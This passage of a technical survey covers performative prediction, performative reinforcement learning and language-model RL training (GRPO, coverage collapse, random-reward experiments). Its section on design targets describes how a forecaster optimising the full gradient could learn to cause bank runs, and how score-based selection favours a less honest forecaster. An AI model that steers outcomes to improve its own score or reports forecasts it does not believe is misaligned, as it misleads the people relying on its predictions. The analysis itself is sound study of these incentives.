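If the factor is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together, so all models converge to a single one that retraining leaves unchanged. In the forecast example, the factor is 0.6, because each round multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 0.6.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable model lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, where $L_z$ measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. They conclude that a stable model approximately minimises the loss when influence is weak. In the example, where influence is moderately strong, the bound is 0.6 and the true distance is 0.5, half the range of possible forecasts. Their losses differ by only 0.05, but this is the largest difference possible in the example.

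Stable and optimal models can also coincide. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) use the example of travel times in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather, rain would add 12, and each minute of predicted delay keeps enough people at home to shorten the trip by half a minute. A forecast of 38 minutes on rainy days is then stable, because the predicted delay of 8 minutes removes 4 of the 12. It is also optimal, because its error is zero. This forecast changes the average travel time but cannot make travel times more predictable. With a yes-or-no event, a forecast that changes the probability always changes the predictability too, except at the margin when the probability is one half.

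### Learning from one outcome at a time

A real forecaster observes outcomes rather than probabilities. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two ways of training on these outcomes. *Greedy* deployment updates the model after every outcome and publishes the new version immediately. *Lazy* deployment collects several outcomes and makes several updates before publishing again. Both converge to the stable model if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Above this threshold, gradient steps on current data fail to converge for some problems, whatever the step sizes.

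With greedy deployment and suitable step sizes, the mean squared distance from the stable model shrinks like $1/k$ after $k$ outcomes. Lazy deployment can need far fewer published versions, but it has to collect a growing number of outcomes for each. In the experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when the model's influence was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong.

The speed of convergence depends on the step size. If the forecaster in the example always publishes the share of past events that happened, the step size is $1/k$. An early run of events then raises the forecast, which makes further events more likely, so the average corrects slowly. The expected gap from 0.5 shrinks only like $k^{-0.4}$, and reducing it tenfold takes about 300 times as many outcomes. Steps 2.5 times as large restore the $1/k$ rate for the mean squared distance.

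### When no single model is stable

The convergence theorem assumes that a small change to the model causes only a small change in the data. This assumption fails when someone uses a cutoff to act on the model's predictions. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where students can get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Their actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

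In an extreme version from Perdomo and colleagues, an event is certain if its forecast is below 1/2 and impossible otherwise. No forecast is stable, and retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Even where stable models exist, finding one can be computationally intractable once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by allowing a *mixture*, which picks a model at random each time. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower expected loss on the data that result from using the mixture. Their theorem concerns *no-regret* learners, whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever data arrive. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. Gradient descent with shrinking steps is a no-regret learner if the loss is convex.

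They prove that if one picks uniformly among the models from $T$ rounds of such learning, the mixture is stable up to an error of at most the regret divided by $T$. The proof needs no assumption about how the data respond to the models. Low regret means that no alternative would have done much better on the outcomes that occurred. Stability requires the same for expected losses. Each outcome arises only after the learner has fixed its model, so the differences between actual and expected losses average out to zero.

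In the cutoff example, suppose a forecaster starts at 1/2 and then publishes the average of all past outcomes, which gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on. The forecasts approach 1/2, and the event happens every other time. The mixture becomes stable because no constant forecast fits this record better than 1/2. A stable mixture is accurate on average, but its individual forecasts can still be badly wrong. Here they all are, because the event never happens after a forecast of 1/2 and always happens after one slightly below it.

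### Scoring rules and honest forecasts

A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting what it believes, as long as the report does not affect the outcome. Negative squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both examples. A rule is strictly proper if, under the same condition, any other report has a lower expected score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) lets the report affect the outcome. It calls a forecast $p$ honest if $f(p) = p$, where $f(p)$ is what the forecaster believes once $p$ is public. For a strictly proper rule, the honest forecasts are exactly the performatively stable ones.

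They split the slope of the expected score into the same two terms as above. For a yes-or-no event and squared error, the slope is

$$2\,(f(p) - p) \;+\; f'(p)\,(2p - 1)$$

An honest forecast makes the first term zero. The second is zero only if the forecast has no marginal influence on the event or if $p = 1/2$. The running example is unusual because its honest forecast is 1/2. Suppose that $f(p) = 0.28 + 0.3p$. Retraining then converges to 0.4, which is not a stationary point of the full gradient. The best score comes from a forecast of 0.325, after which the event happens with probability 0.3775.

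Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only honest forecast does not get the best score. They also show that this is the normal case. If one draws the response $f$ at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, then with probability one no forecast strictly between the extremes is both honest and best-scoring.

They also show that, under squared error, the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event differs from the true probability by at most the maximum slope of $f$ times the forecast's distance from 1/2. In the last example, this bound is $0.3 \times 0.175 = 0.0525$, which equals the actual error. In their simulations of events with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear responses, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true distribution was 0.10. These responses were artificial, so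 the result shows only that substantial errors can occur without a response designed to produce them.

A different scoring rule can help if there are only two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules, such as a score of $e^{Kp}(1 + K(y-p))$, and show that a large enough $K$ makes the error arbitrarily small. In the running example, $K = 60$ moves the best-scoring forecast to 0.525, where the true probability is 0.515. But under this rule, a given misreport lowers the expected score $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Training on such scores would barely push a model toward accuracy near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has this kind of imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error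 arbitrarily small.

So they look at changing the training instead. The methods they compare all improve the forecast while holding the distribution of outcomes fixed:

- Repeated retraining and repeated gradient descent converge to honest forecasts under conditions like those of Perdomo and colleagues.
- In a no-regret setting that they define, regret grows slowly exactly when the total prediction error does. This is a stronger result than the one for mixtures, where individual forecasts can stay wrong.
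- In a prediction market, where traders bet on the event and the price serves as the forecast, the price is close to honest if every trader is small. A small trader can hardly move the price and so gains little from trying to influence the event.

### Policies that change their environment

The same distinction applies to reinforcement learning. An ordinary Markov decision process has fixed rewards and transition probabilities. In *performative reinforcement learning*, they depend on the deployed policy $\pi$, and the resulting environment is written $M(\pi)$. For example, other drivers learn to cut off a self-driving car that drives carefully.

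Let $V_M(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, and let $M(\pi)$ be the environment that $\pi$ brings about. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, call $\pi$ stable if it maximises expected return in $M(\pi)$, with that environment held fixed. It is optimal if $V_{M(\pi)}(\pi)$ is as high as possible. With a single state, a stable policy is the same as a ratifiable policy in the sense of Bell and colleagues. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is stable and earns 5, while always taking one box is optimal and earns 10.

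An ordinary policy gradient does not find the optimum here, because the policy gradient theorem assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$. The theorem gives the gradient of the return in the current environment but leaves out how the policy changes that environment.

### Local and global stability

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether mixtures of policies can achieve stability without assumptions about the environment, as they can for predictions. The answer depends on the definition of stability. For a single policy $\pi$, two measures of how far it is from stable are

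$$\text{global gap} = \max_{\pi'} \sum_s d^{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,A(s,a)$$

$$\text{local gap} = \max_{\pi'} \sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,A(s,a)$$

The advantages $A$ and visit counts $d$ are those of $M(\pi)$. The global gap is the most that any other policy could gain in the current environment. The local gap uses the same advantages but weights them by how often the *current* policy visits each state. For a mixture, we average over its policies before taking the maximum.

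The local gap is the steepest slope of the return from $\pi$ toward any other policy, with the environment held fixed. Mandal concludes that a single policy is locally stable exactly when it is a stationary point of the ordinary policy gradient. The agent that always took the left door, and would not have pressed the button behind the right one, was locally but not globally stable.

Learners can always reach local stability. Mandal's algorithm gives each state its own no-regret learner, which after each deployment updates

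$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_t(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, w_t(s)\, Q_t(s,a)\big)$$

where $w_t(s)$ is the share of discounted time that the deployed policy spends in state $s$. The regret guarantee in each state holds for any sequence of values, so it doesn't matter how the environment produces them. Adding the regrets over the states gives the local gap of the mixture of all deployed policies, which after $T$ rounds is at most

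$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\ln|\mathcal{A}|}{2T}}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. Here $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. The bound goes to zero even if the environment responds abruptly or with hostility, but slowly. With ten states, two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, where no return can exceed 10, guaranteeing a gap below 1 takes about 35,000 deployments. The result also assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn from the mixture each time. If people respond to the mixture as a whole, it does not apply.

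### The survival chain

In some environments, no mixture is globally stable. To prove this, Mandal uses a chain of steps that the agent must survive to earn any reward. Each step has one safe action and one risky one, and the safe action is the same at every step. The environment responds to each deployed policy with the version of the chain in which that policy does worse.

Take ten steps and a 20% risk of failure from the wrong action. A policy that picks each action half the time survives a step with probability 0.9. Consider a mixture that leans very slightly toward action 1 half the time and very slightly toward action 2 the other half. It meets both versions of the chain equally often. The table gives the chance of surviving all ten steps for this mixture and for two alternatives, with the environments held fixed:

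| Policy | Action 1 safe | Action 2 safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action half the time | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Action 1 at one step, otherwise the same | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Action 1 at every step | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

Changing the policy at one step does not raise the average return, so the mixture is locally stable, or arbitrarily close to it. Changing all ten steps at once raises the average to 0.55, because the chances of survival multiply along the chain. The even policy is therefore a saddle point of the average return over the two fixed environments, much as in the game with two cooperating agents.

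No other mixture does better. In either version of the chain, one of the two constant policies survives with certainty and the other with probability 0.11, so their average survival probability is 0.55. No deployed policy survives with probability above 0.35, because it always faces the version in which it does worse. So for any mixture, at least one constant policy does better by at least 0.2 on the environments that the mixture brought about.

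Despite this failure, the even policy is performatively optimal, meaning that no policy can do better than its 35% survival rate once deployed. If the agent deployed "action 1 at every step", the environment would make action 2 the safe one, and the agent would survive only 11% of the time. The failure matters for a team that retrains on pooled past data, because a constant policy always looks better on that data than the policy the team has deployed.

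Mandal recovers global stability, up to a gap of at most $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$, by assuming that no policy shifts the transition probabilities by more than $\epsilon_P$ from a fixed reference. Rewards may still respond to the policy in any way. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is $900\,\epsilon_P$, so with returns of at most 10 it is informative only if $\epsilon_P$ is below about 0.01. The theorem behind Mandal's claim that a gap proportional to $\epsilon_P$ is unavoidable covers only learners with a limited number of trajectories. A two-step survival chain has a permanent gap, but of the smaller order $\epsilon_P^2$.

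### Following the full gradient

Other researchers aim for the performative optimum. Repeating the proof of the policy gradient theorem with rewards $r_\pi$ and transition probabilities $P_\pi$ that depend on the policy gives two extra terms:

$$\nabla J = \sum_s d(s)\sum_a \Big[\nabla\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a) + \pi(a|s)\Big(\nabla r_\pi(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\nabla P_\pi(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big)\Big]$$

They describe how the rewards and the transitions respond to the policy. An agent cannot work out these responses from its own action probabilities, so it has to estimate them or assume something about them. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the theorem for this setting, build an algorithm on it, and analyse the algorithm for softmax policies with and without an entropy bonus.

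Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the full gradient by deploying pairs of slightly different policies and comparing their returns. They prove that their algorithm gets close to the performative optimum in polynomial time, under these assumptions:

- The rewards and transition probabilities respond smoothly to the policy.
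- Every policy visits every state at least a fixed share $D$ of the time.
- The objective includes an entropy bonus strong enough to dominate the environment's response.

Together these make every stationary point of the full gradient optimal. (Mandal's stationary points are those of the gradient with the environment held fixed, so the two results do not conflict.)

The proof covers only environments whose transitions hardly respond to the policy. In Chen and Huang's formula, both the benefit of the bonus and part of the harm from the environment's response grow with the bonus's weight, so if the transitions are too sensitive to the policy, no weight is large enough. With ten states, two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, $D$ is at most 0.1, and the transition probabilities can then change by at most about 0.000002 per unit of change in the policy. The constants in such proofs are usually loose,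 though, and in Chen and Huang's experiments the algorithm found better policies than retraining did.

A dominant bonus also changes the optimum. In the forecast example, adding a penalty of $0.3(p-0.5)^2$ to the squared error turns 0.5 from the worst forecast into the best, and following the full gradient then leads to 0.5 from any starting point.

Another approach is to model how people respond. Chen, Chen and Li (2024), in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, consider decisions such as college admissions, where applicants can change only a few things about themselves, such as test scores. They assume that applicants know the policy and compare only the few options open to them. A classifier can then learn from each round of applicants which option people choose, and the training procedure can differentiate through the classifier to estimate the distribution term.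 This uses the data from each deployment much more efficiently than comparing whole policies, but the gradient estimate is only as accurate as the model of the applicants. In simulations, the method still worked well when people's responses were abrupt, a case its convergence proof does not cover.

### Which limit a designer should want

For the seller in the opening section, the performative optimum is the better target, because the seller wants profit and the stable margin of 10 earns nothing. A forecaster's score, however, is only a proxy for how useful the forecasts are. In the running example, a forecast of 1 scores better than a forecast of 0.5, but it misleads readers by 20 percentage points and makes the event happen 80% of the time instead of 50%.

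The score also takes no account of whether the event is good or bad. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same expected error, even if the event is a bank failure that one of them makes four times as likely. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a bank run whose probability after a forecast $p$ is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac32\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

The honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9. Announcing a run with certainty lowers it to 0.054, because a run then follows about 95% of the time. A forecaster trained on the full gradient could therefore learn to cause bank runs because they are easy to predict.

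Honest training avoids that incentive but does not guarantee a good outcome. In this example retraining has two attractors, 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.6 separates their basins. A first forecast of 0.55 therefore leads to a 10% chance of a run, and one of 0.65 leads to a 90% chance. Both final forecasts are honest, so requiring honesty does not determine which one retraining reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues still consider this safer, because the outcome depends on the starting point and the forecaster is not optimising the outcome for any goal. They suggest using such a system only when there is a single honest forecast and its consequences are acceptable. If there are several, a designer who knows the basins can choose the starting point deliberately.

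Sometimes neither limit is what the designer needs. Rodemann and colleagues study employment offices that predict who is at risk of long-term unemployment and offer those people job training. If the job training works, people with high predicted risks find jobs and the predictions look wrong. Retraining the model on these outcomes would lower the predicted risks of the people whom the job training helps. The office would do better to predict what would happen without the job training and measure its effect separately. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a similar proposal to ask AI forecasters only about situations that the forecast cannot influence. But someone has to observe such situations, for example by withholding some forecasts or job training places at random.

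A designer who wants the honest limit also has to watch how the organisation chooses among its forecasters. Suppose an editor tries out two forecasters, each on its own set of events that respond as in the running example. The honest one always publishes 0.5 and has an expected squared error of 0.25, while the other always publishes 1 and has an expected squared error of 0.2. After about 250 events each, the difference in their average errors would typically be two standard errors. Keeping the better scorer, as population-based training would, would favour the less honest forecaster, even if both had learned only from the fixed-data gradient.

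## Language models trained on their own samples

A language model in reinforcement learning also shapes the data it learns from. It writes answers to a set of questions, a program or another model scores them, and each update makes the better answers more likely. The model's answers do not change the questions, so the environment is stable in the sense of the last section. But the model learns only from answers it still produces, and training can make some of the best ones very rare.

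In the terms used so far, the question is the state and the complete answer is the action, although the model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Scoring answers against one another

A widely used method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

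$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one answer out of eight is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. The update raises the probability of every token in the right answer and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones.

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, there is nothing to compare, so the group contributes no reward gradient. With a success rate of 1% and groups of eight, this happens $0.99^8 \approx 92\%$ of the time. It happens just as often at a success rate of 99%, but at that point the model has little left to learn.

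Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what training optimises. Let $p$ be the success rate on a question and $K$ the number of right answers in the group. Averaged over right answers, $\nabla\log\pi$ is $\nabla p/p$, and averaged over wrong ones it is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. Without clipping (explained below), the expected update is therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\sqrt{K(G-K)}}{G\,p(1-p)}\;\nabla p \;\;\approx\;\; \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \;=\; \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big) \quad\text{for large } G$$

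Unlike the common discounted update, this one follows an objective, though one other than the average success rate. With very large groups, it multiplies a question's gradient by 10 at a success rate of 1% and by 2 at a success rate of 50%. The update would then favor a change that raises one question from 1% to 2% and lowers another from 50% to 48%, even though this lowers the average. With groups of eight, the multipliers are only 2.6 and 1.9, because so many groups at 1% contain no right answer.

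### Questions with almost no gradient

The problem of uninformative groups predates GRPO. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proved that the expected gradient for a question is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small. Subtracting the average reward $\bar r$ does not change the expected gradient, so the expected gradient equals $\mathbb{E}[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi]$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the typical size of $\nabla\log\pi$.

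A model that almost always gives the same wrong answer to a question has a tiny reward gradient on that question, even though its average reward can be far from the maximum. The same happens to the single agent near a suboptimal corner. Supervised training on a correct answer does not have this weakness, because it doesn't multiply the update by the model's probability of giving that answer.

The same paper shows that two standard tools, PPO and the Adam optimiser, do not help. PPO, the clipped method on which GRPO is based, has a vanishing expected gradient on the same questions. Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a question whose rewards vary little still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. GRPO helps more because it divides by the standard deviation separately for each question, but it cannot rescale a group in which all the rewards are equal.

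A low success rate does not always prevent learning, though. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained saved versions of the open model OLMo-2 from different points in its original training. A version near the end of pretraining solved only 2.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems, and reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 percentage points. Two other versions started at 3.5%, but their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Gradients can differ greatly at the same average success rate, because one model may solve a few questions half the time and the rest never, while another solves every question one time in forty.

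### Coverage collapse

A question can also lose its gradient during training, even if the original model answered it well. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this with *response coverage*:

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\,|\,x)}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of best answers to question $x$. Coverage is the expected number of samples the model needs to give a best answer, averaged over the questions, so lower is better. A few very hard questions can dominate the average. If a model gives a best answer half the time on 99 questions and one time in a thousand on the hundredth, its coverage is about 12.

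Their main negative result concerns a single question. The *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning, gives a best answer at least one time in six. Training uses exact policy gradients, with one softmax parameter per answer. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward and stay there, training first passes through a policy $\pi_t$ with

$$\mathcal{C}_{\pi_t} = e^{\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})} \qquad\text{and needs at least on the order of}\qquad \frac{\mathcal{C}_{\pi_t}}{\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}} \;\text{ steps,}$$

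where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\Theta$ hides constants. The best answer becomes exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*.

The mechanism is the same as in the three-action example, where a more common action's parameter rose faster than the best action's. The new result is that the loss can be exponential even from a good starting point.

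Once the answer is rare, its gradient is tiny, so even exact gradients raise its probability only slowly. A learner that samples eight answers per step would wait about 125,000 steps on average to see an answer with a probability of one in a million, and until then its samples provide no evidence that the answer is good. The base model gave the answer a probability of one in six, so 26 samples from it would include the answer 99% of the time.

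Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, $\frac{1}{\eta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$, where the KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage can still collapse at any strength of this penalty that lets the policy get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. Getting that close requires a small weight $1/\eta$, of order $\varepsilon$. The penalty acts like a bonus of $\frac{1}{\eta}\log(\pi_{\text{base}}/\pi)$ added to an answer's reward. At a weight of 0.01, an answer that has become a thousand times rarer than under the base model gets a bonus of only 0.07, and the gradient multiplies this bonus by the answer's small probability.

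### What a reference reset changes

Huang and colleagues study a remedy that resets the reference, the model that the penalty compares the policy with. Training runs in rounds, and at the start of each round the current policy becomes the new reference, without reloading the base model. The penalty can then be strong, because the policy only has to improve a little before the next reset.

If each round finds the exact optimum of its penalised objective, the policies are

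$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\,e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_t(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,e^{t\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

Every round raises the odds of a best answer against any worse one, so best answers never become rarer. For a single choice, one exact round is the same as a natural policy gradient step. In the three-action example, with $\eta = 1$, the first round raises the best action's probability from 0.010 to 0.0125, and after 44 rounds it is the likeliest action. Under the ordinary gradient, that probability fell for about 15,000 steps. The shortfall after $t$ rounds is at most $\log\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}/(\eta t)$. With a base coverage of 6 and $\eta = 1$, it is below 0.01 after 180 rounds.

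Real training solves each round only approximately, and the errors could accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that if each round ends close enough to its optimum, then on most questions every policy along the way gives a best answer at least half as often as the base model did. With 100 rounds, this is guaranteed for only 79% of questions.

They also show that gradient steps can get close enough in each round when the policy is a softmax over fixed features and the reward is linear in those features. The strong penalty keeps every answer's probability within a constant factor of its probability under the reference, so no answer can vanish within a round. The total number of steps grows like $1/\varepsilon^3$, compared with $e^{\Omega(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$ for the fixed reference on their difficult question.

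These formulas do not determine which method is faster at moderate accuracy. With every hidden constant set to 1, the exponential exceeds the cubic only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0035. A numerical run on a version of the difficult question gives more direct evidence. With exact gradients and a reset every 100 steps, coverage kept improving, while the method with a fixed reference stayed on a plateau for a long time.

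Some developers already reset the reference. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek, Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 among the examples. They also note that many teams take only one to four gradient steps per round and either omit the penalty or treat it as if the reference were fixed. The theory Huang and colleagues develop recommends a strong penalty and enough steps to nearly solve each round.

The theory assumes that a whole answer is a single action and that the model's features stay fixed, but neither is true in real training. A reset is also better at preventing a collapse than at undoing one. With exact updates, an answer that has already become a million times rarer would return at a rate set by its advantage in reward, but a learner that relies on samples would probably never sample it.

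### Rewards from a coin toss

So far the reward has carried information about the answers. Replacing it with a coin toss tests what the update favours by itself. If the reward $r$ is independent of the answer $y$, the expected policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[r]\;\sum_y \nabla\pi(y|x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. Group-relative advantages do not change this. They depend only on the coin tosses, so they are also independent of the answers. Without clipping, every policy is therefore a stationary point of the expected update. (The same cancellation made REINFORCE ignore its previous action in the prisoner's dilemma test.)

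Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this test with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that its developers had specialised for mathematics. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. After 300 steps with different rewards, its accuracy had risen by these amounts:

| The reward is 1 if the answer ... | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| is correct | 29.1 |
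| matches the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| wins a coin toss | 21.4 |
| has its result in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Other models behaved differently. OLMo2-7B gained substantially only from correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with uninformative ones.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes a Python program as part of its answer and predicts the output without being able to run it. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and those were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Forcing each answer to begin with a sentence about using Python raised Qwen's accuracy to 64.4% without any training, but the same sentence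 lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

This explains how accuracy can rise, but not why a coin toss would strengthen the habit. Zero expected update does not mean that nothing moves, since each actual update is random. Suppose the model's only choice is whether to write code, with a single softmax parameter $\theta$. The expected value of $\theta$ then stays where it started, at 0.62 for a share of 65%. Shares of 95% and 5% correspond to $\theta = 2.94$ and $-2.94$. With small steps, the chance of reaching 95% before 5% is

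$$\frac{0.62 + 2.94}{2 \times 2.94} \approx 60\%$$

Noise alone would therefore produce a code-writing model in some runs and remove the habit in others. For the habit to increase in almost every run, the update would have to be biased.

### The clipping explanation

The bias that Shao and colleagues propose comes from *clipping*. GRPO usually makes several updates on one batch of answers. To keep the policy from moving too far, it tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. With a typical limit of 0.2, an answer with a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once the ratio is above 1.2, and an answer with a negative advantage stops lowering it once the ratio is below 0.8.

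If updates from other answers have already moved a token's ratio above the upper limit of 1.2, only downward pushes remain, so the expected push is downward. Below the lower limit of 0.8, the expected push is upward. A token with an old probability above 83% cannot reach a ratio of 1.2, because its new probability would have to exceed 100%. Its ratio can pass only the lower limit, so clipping can favour tokens that were already very likely, even when the reward is pure noise.

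To test this, Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, or changed the batch sizes so that each batch got only one update and the ratio stayed at 1. The run with clipping gained about 21 points. The runs without it showed no reliable improvement over 650 steps, although some did well and others badly with different random seeds. With clipping on, they also varied the probability of a reward from 0.001 to 0.7, and accuracy rose at all four settings. In the one-parameter picture, four rises out of four would happen by chance about 13% of the time, so this is only modest evidence of a bias.

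Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper. In the February 2026 revision, they present clipping bias as the explanation and add that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. In their experiments on the same model, runs with clipping could get worse, while runs without it often improved. Only about 0.1% of tokens reached the upper clipping limit. They calculate that the ordinary part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping cannot drive learning.

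The experiments are stronger evidence than this calculation, which compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards the ordinary part is noise, and its effects partly cancel from one step to the next, whereas a bias adds up. A bias 17 times smaller than the noise would catch up with it after about $17^2 = 289$ steps if it always pointed the same way, and the runs with the large gains lasted 300 steps.

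Chen and colleagues do find that clipping has a different effect. The policy became less random during training with clipping and more random without it, but accuracy could rise in either case. Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models, where damage is the advantage that right answers would get from correct rewards minus what they get from random ones. With $n$ right answers in a group of $G$, the damage averages $n(G-n)/G$, which shrinks as $n$ rises above half the group, but also as $n$ falls below half. Since random rewards give right answers an average advantage of zero, the average damage always equals the full advantage they would get from correct rewards. The formula may explain why accurate models fluctuate less, but it doesn't explain why accuracy would rise.

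### Contaminated tests and different models

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*: the model had already seen the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and its continuation contained the right answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%.

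They then trained Qwen on arithmetic problems randomly generated by a program, so the model could not have memorised them. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, random rewards gave unstable training without reliable gains, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data ended, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

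Wu and colleagues also question the starting accuracy. The base model does much better on MATH-500 without its developers' chat format. Much of the apparent gain from training only brings the model up to the accuracy it already had without that format.

Chen and colleagues reply that contamination cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger model improved with random rewards, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not improve as much. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama and the stronger model show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Their comparison therefore shows that contamination is not sufficient for large gains, but not whether it is necessary.

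The experiments by Mao and colleagues address this more directly because they use newly generated problems. One OLMo-2 version from early in *mid-training* (a later training stage with more curated and task-focused data) started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Results varied widely across its eight runs, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three versions gained more than 10. Memorised test problems cannot explain these gains, though practice with similar problems in mid-training might. Model family alone also doesn't determine whether random rewards help, since OLMo-2 gained nothing from them in the earlier experiments on MATH-500.

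In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version gained 13.7. Both versions were trained on the same number of randomly rewarded wrong answers, so that number cannot explain why the later version gained more.

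A third experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the instruction to solve a maths problem was kept, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The best run is a misleading summary, however, because choosing it requires the correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, but this result applies to the average over runs, not to a run chosen for its accuracy.

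The dispute is still open. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, notes that the main studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Contamination and the chat format probably account for much of the original result on MATH-500, but not for the gains on new problems. Nobody has yet shown whether those gains come from a bias in the update or from random movement that improves answers more easily in some models than in others. Many runs from the same starting point, with and without clipping, on new problems would help to distinguish these explanations.

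### Preference training on the model's own answers

For many tasks no program can check the answer, so developers train on preferences instead. Someone compares two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The pairs come from a fixed collection in offline training, while in online training the current model writes both answers, so the comparisons reflect what it now produces.

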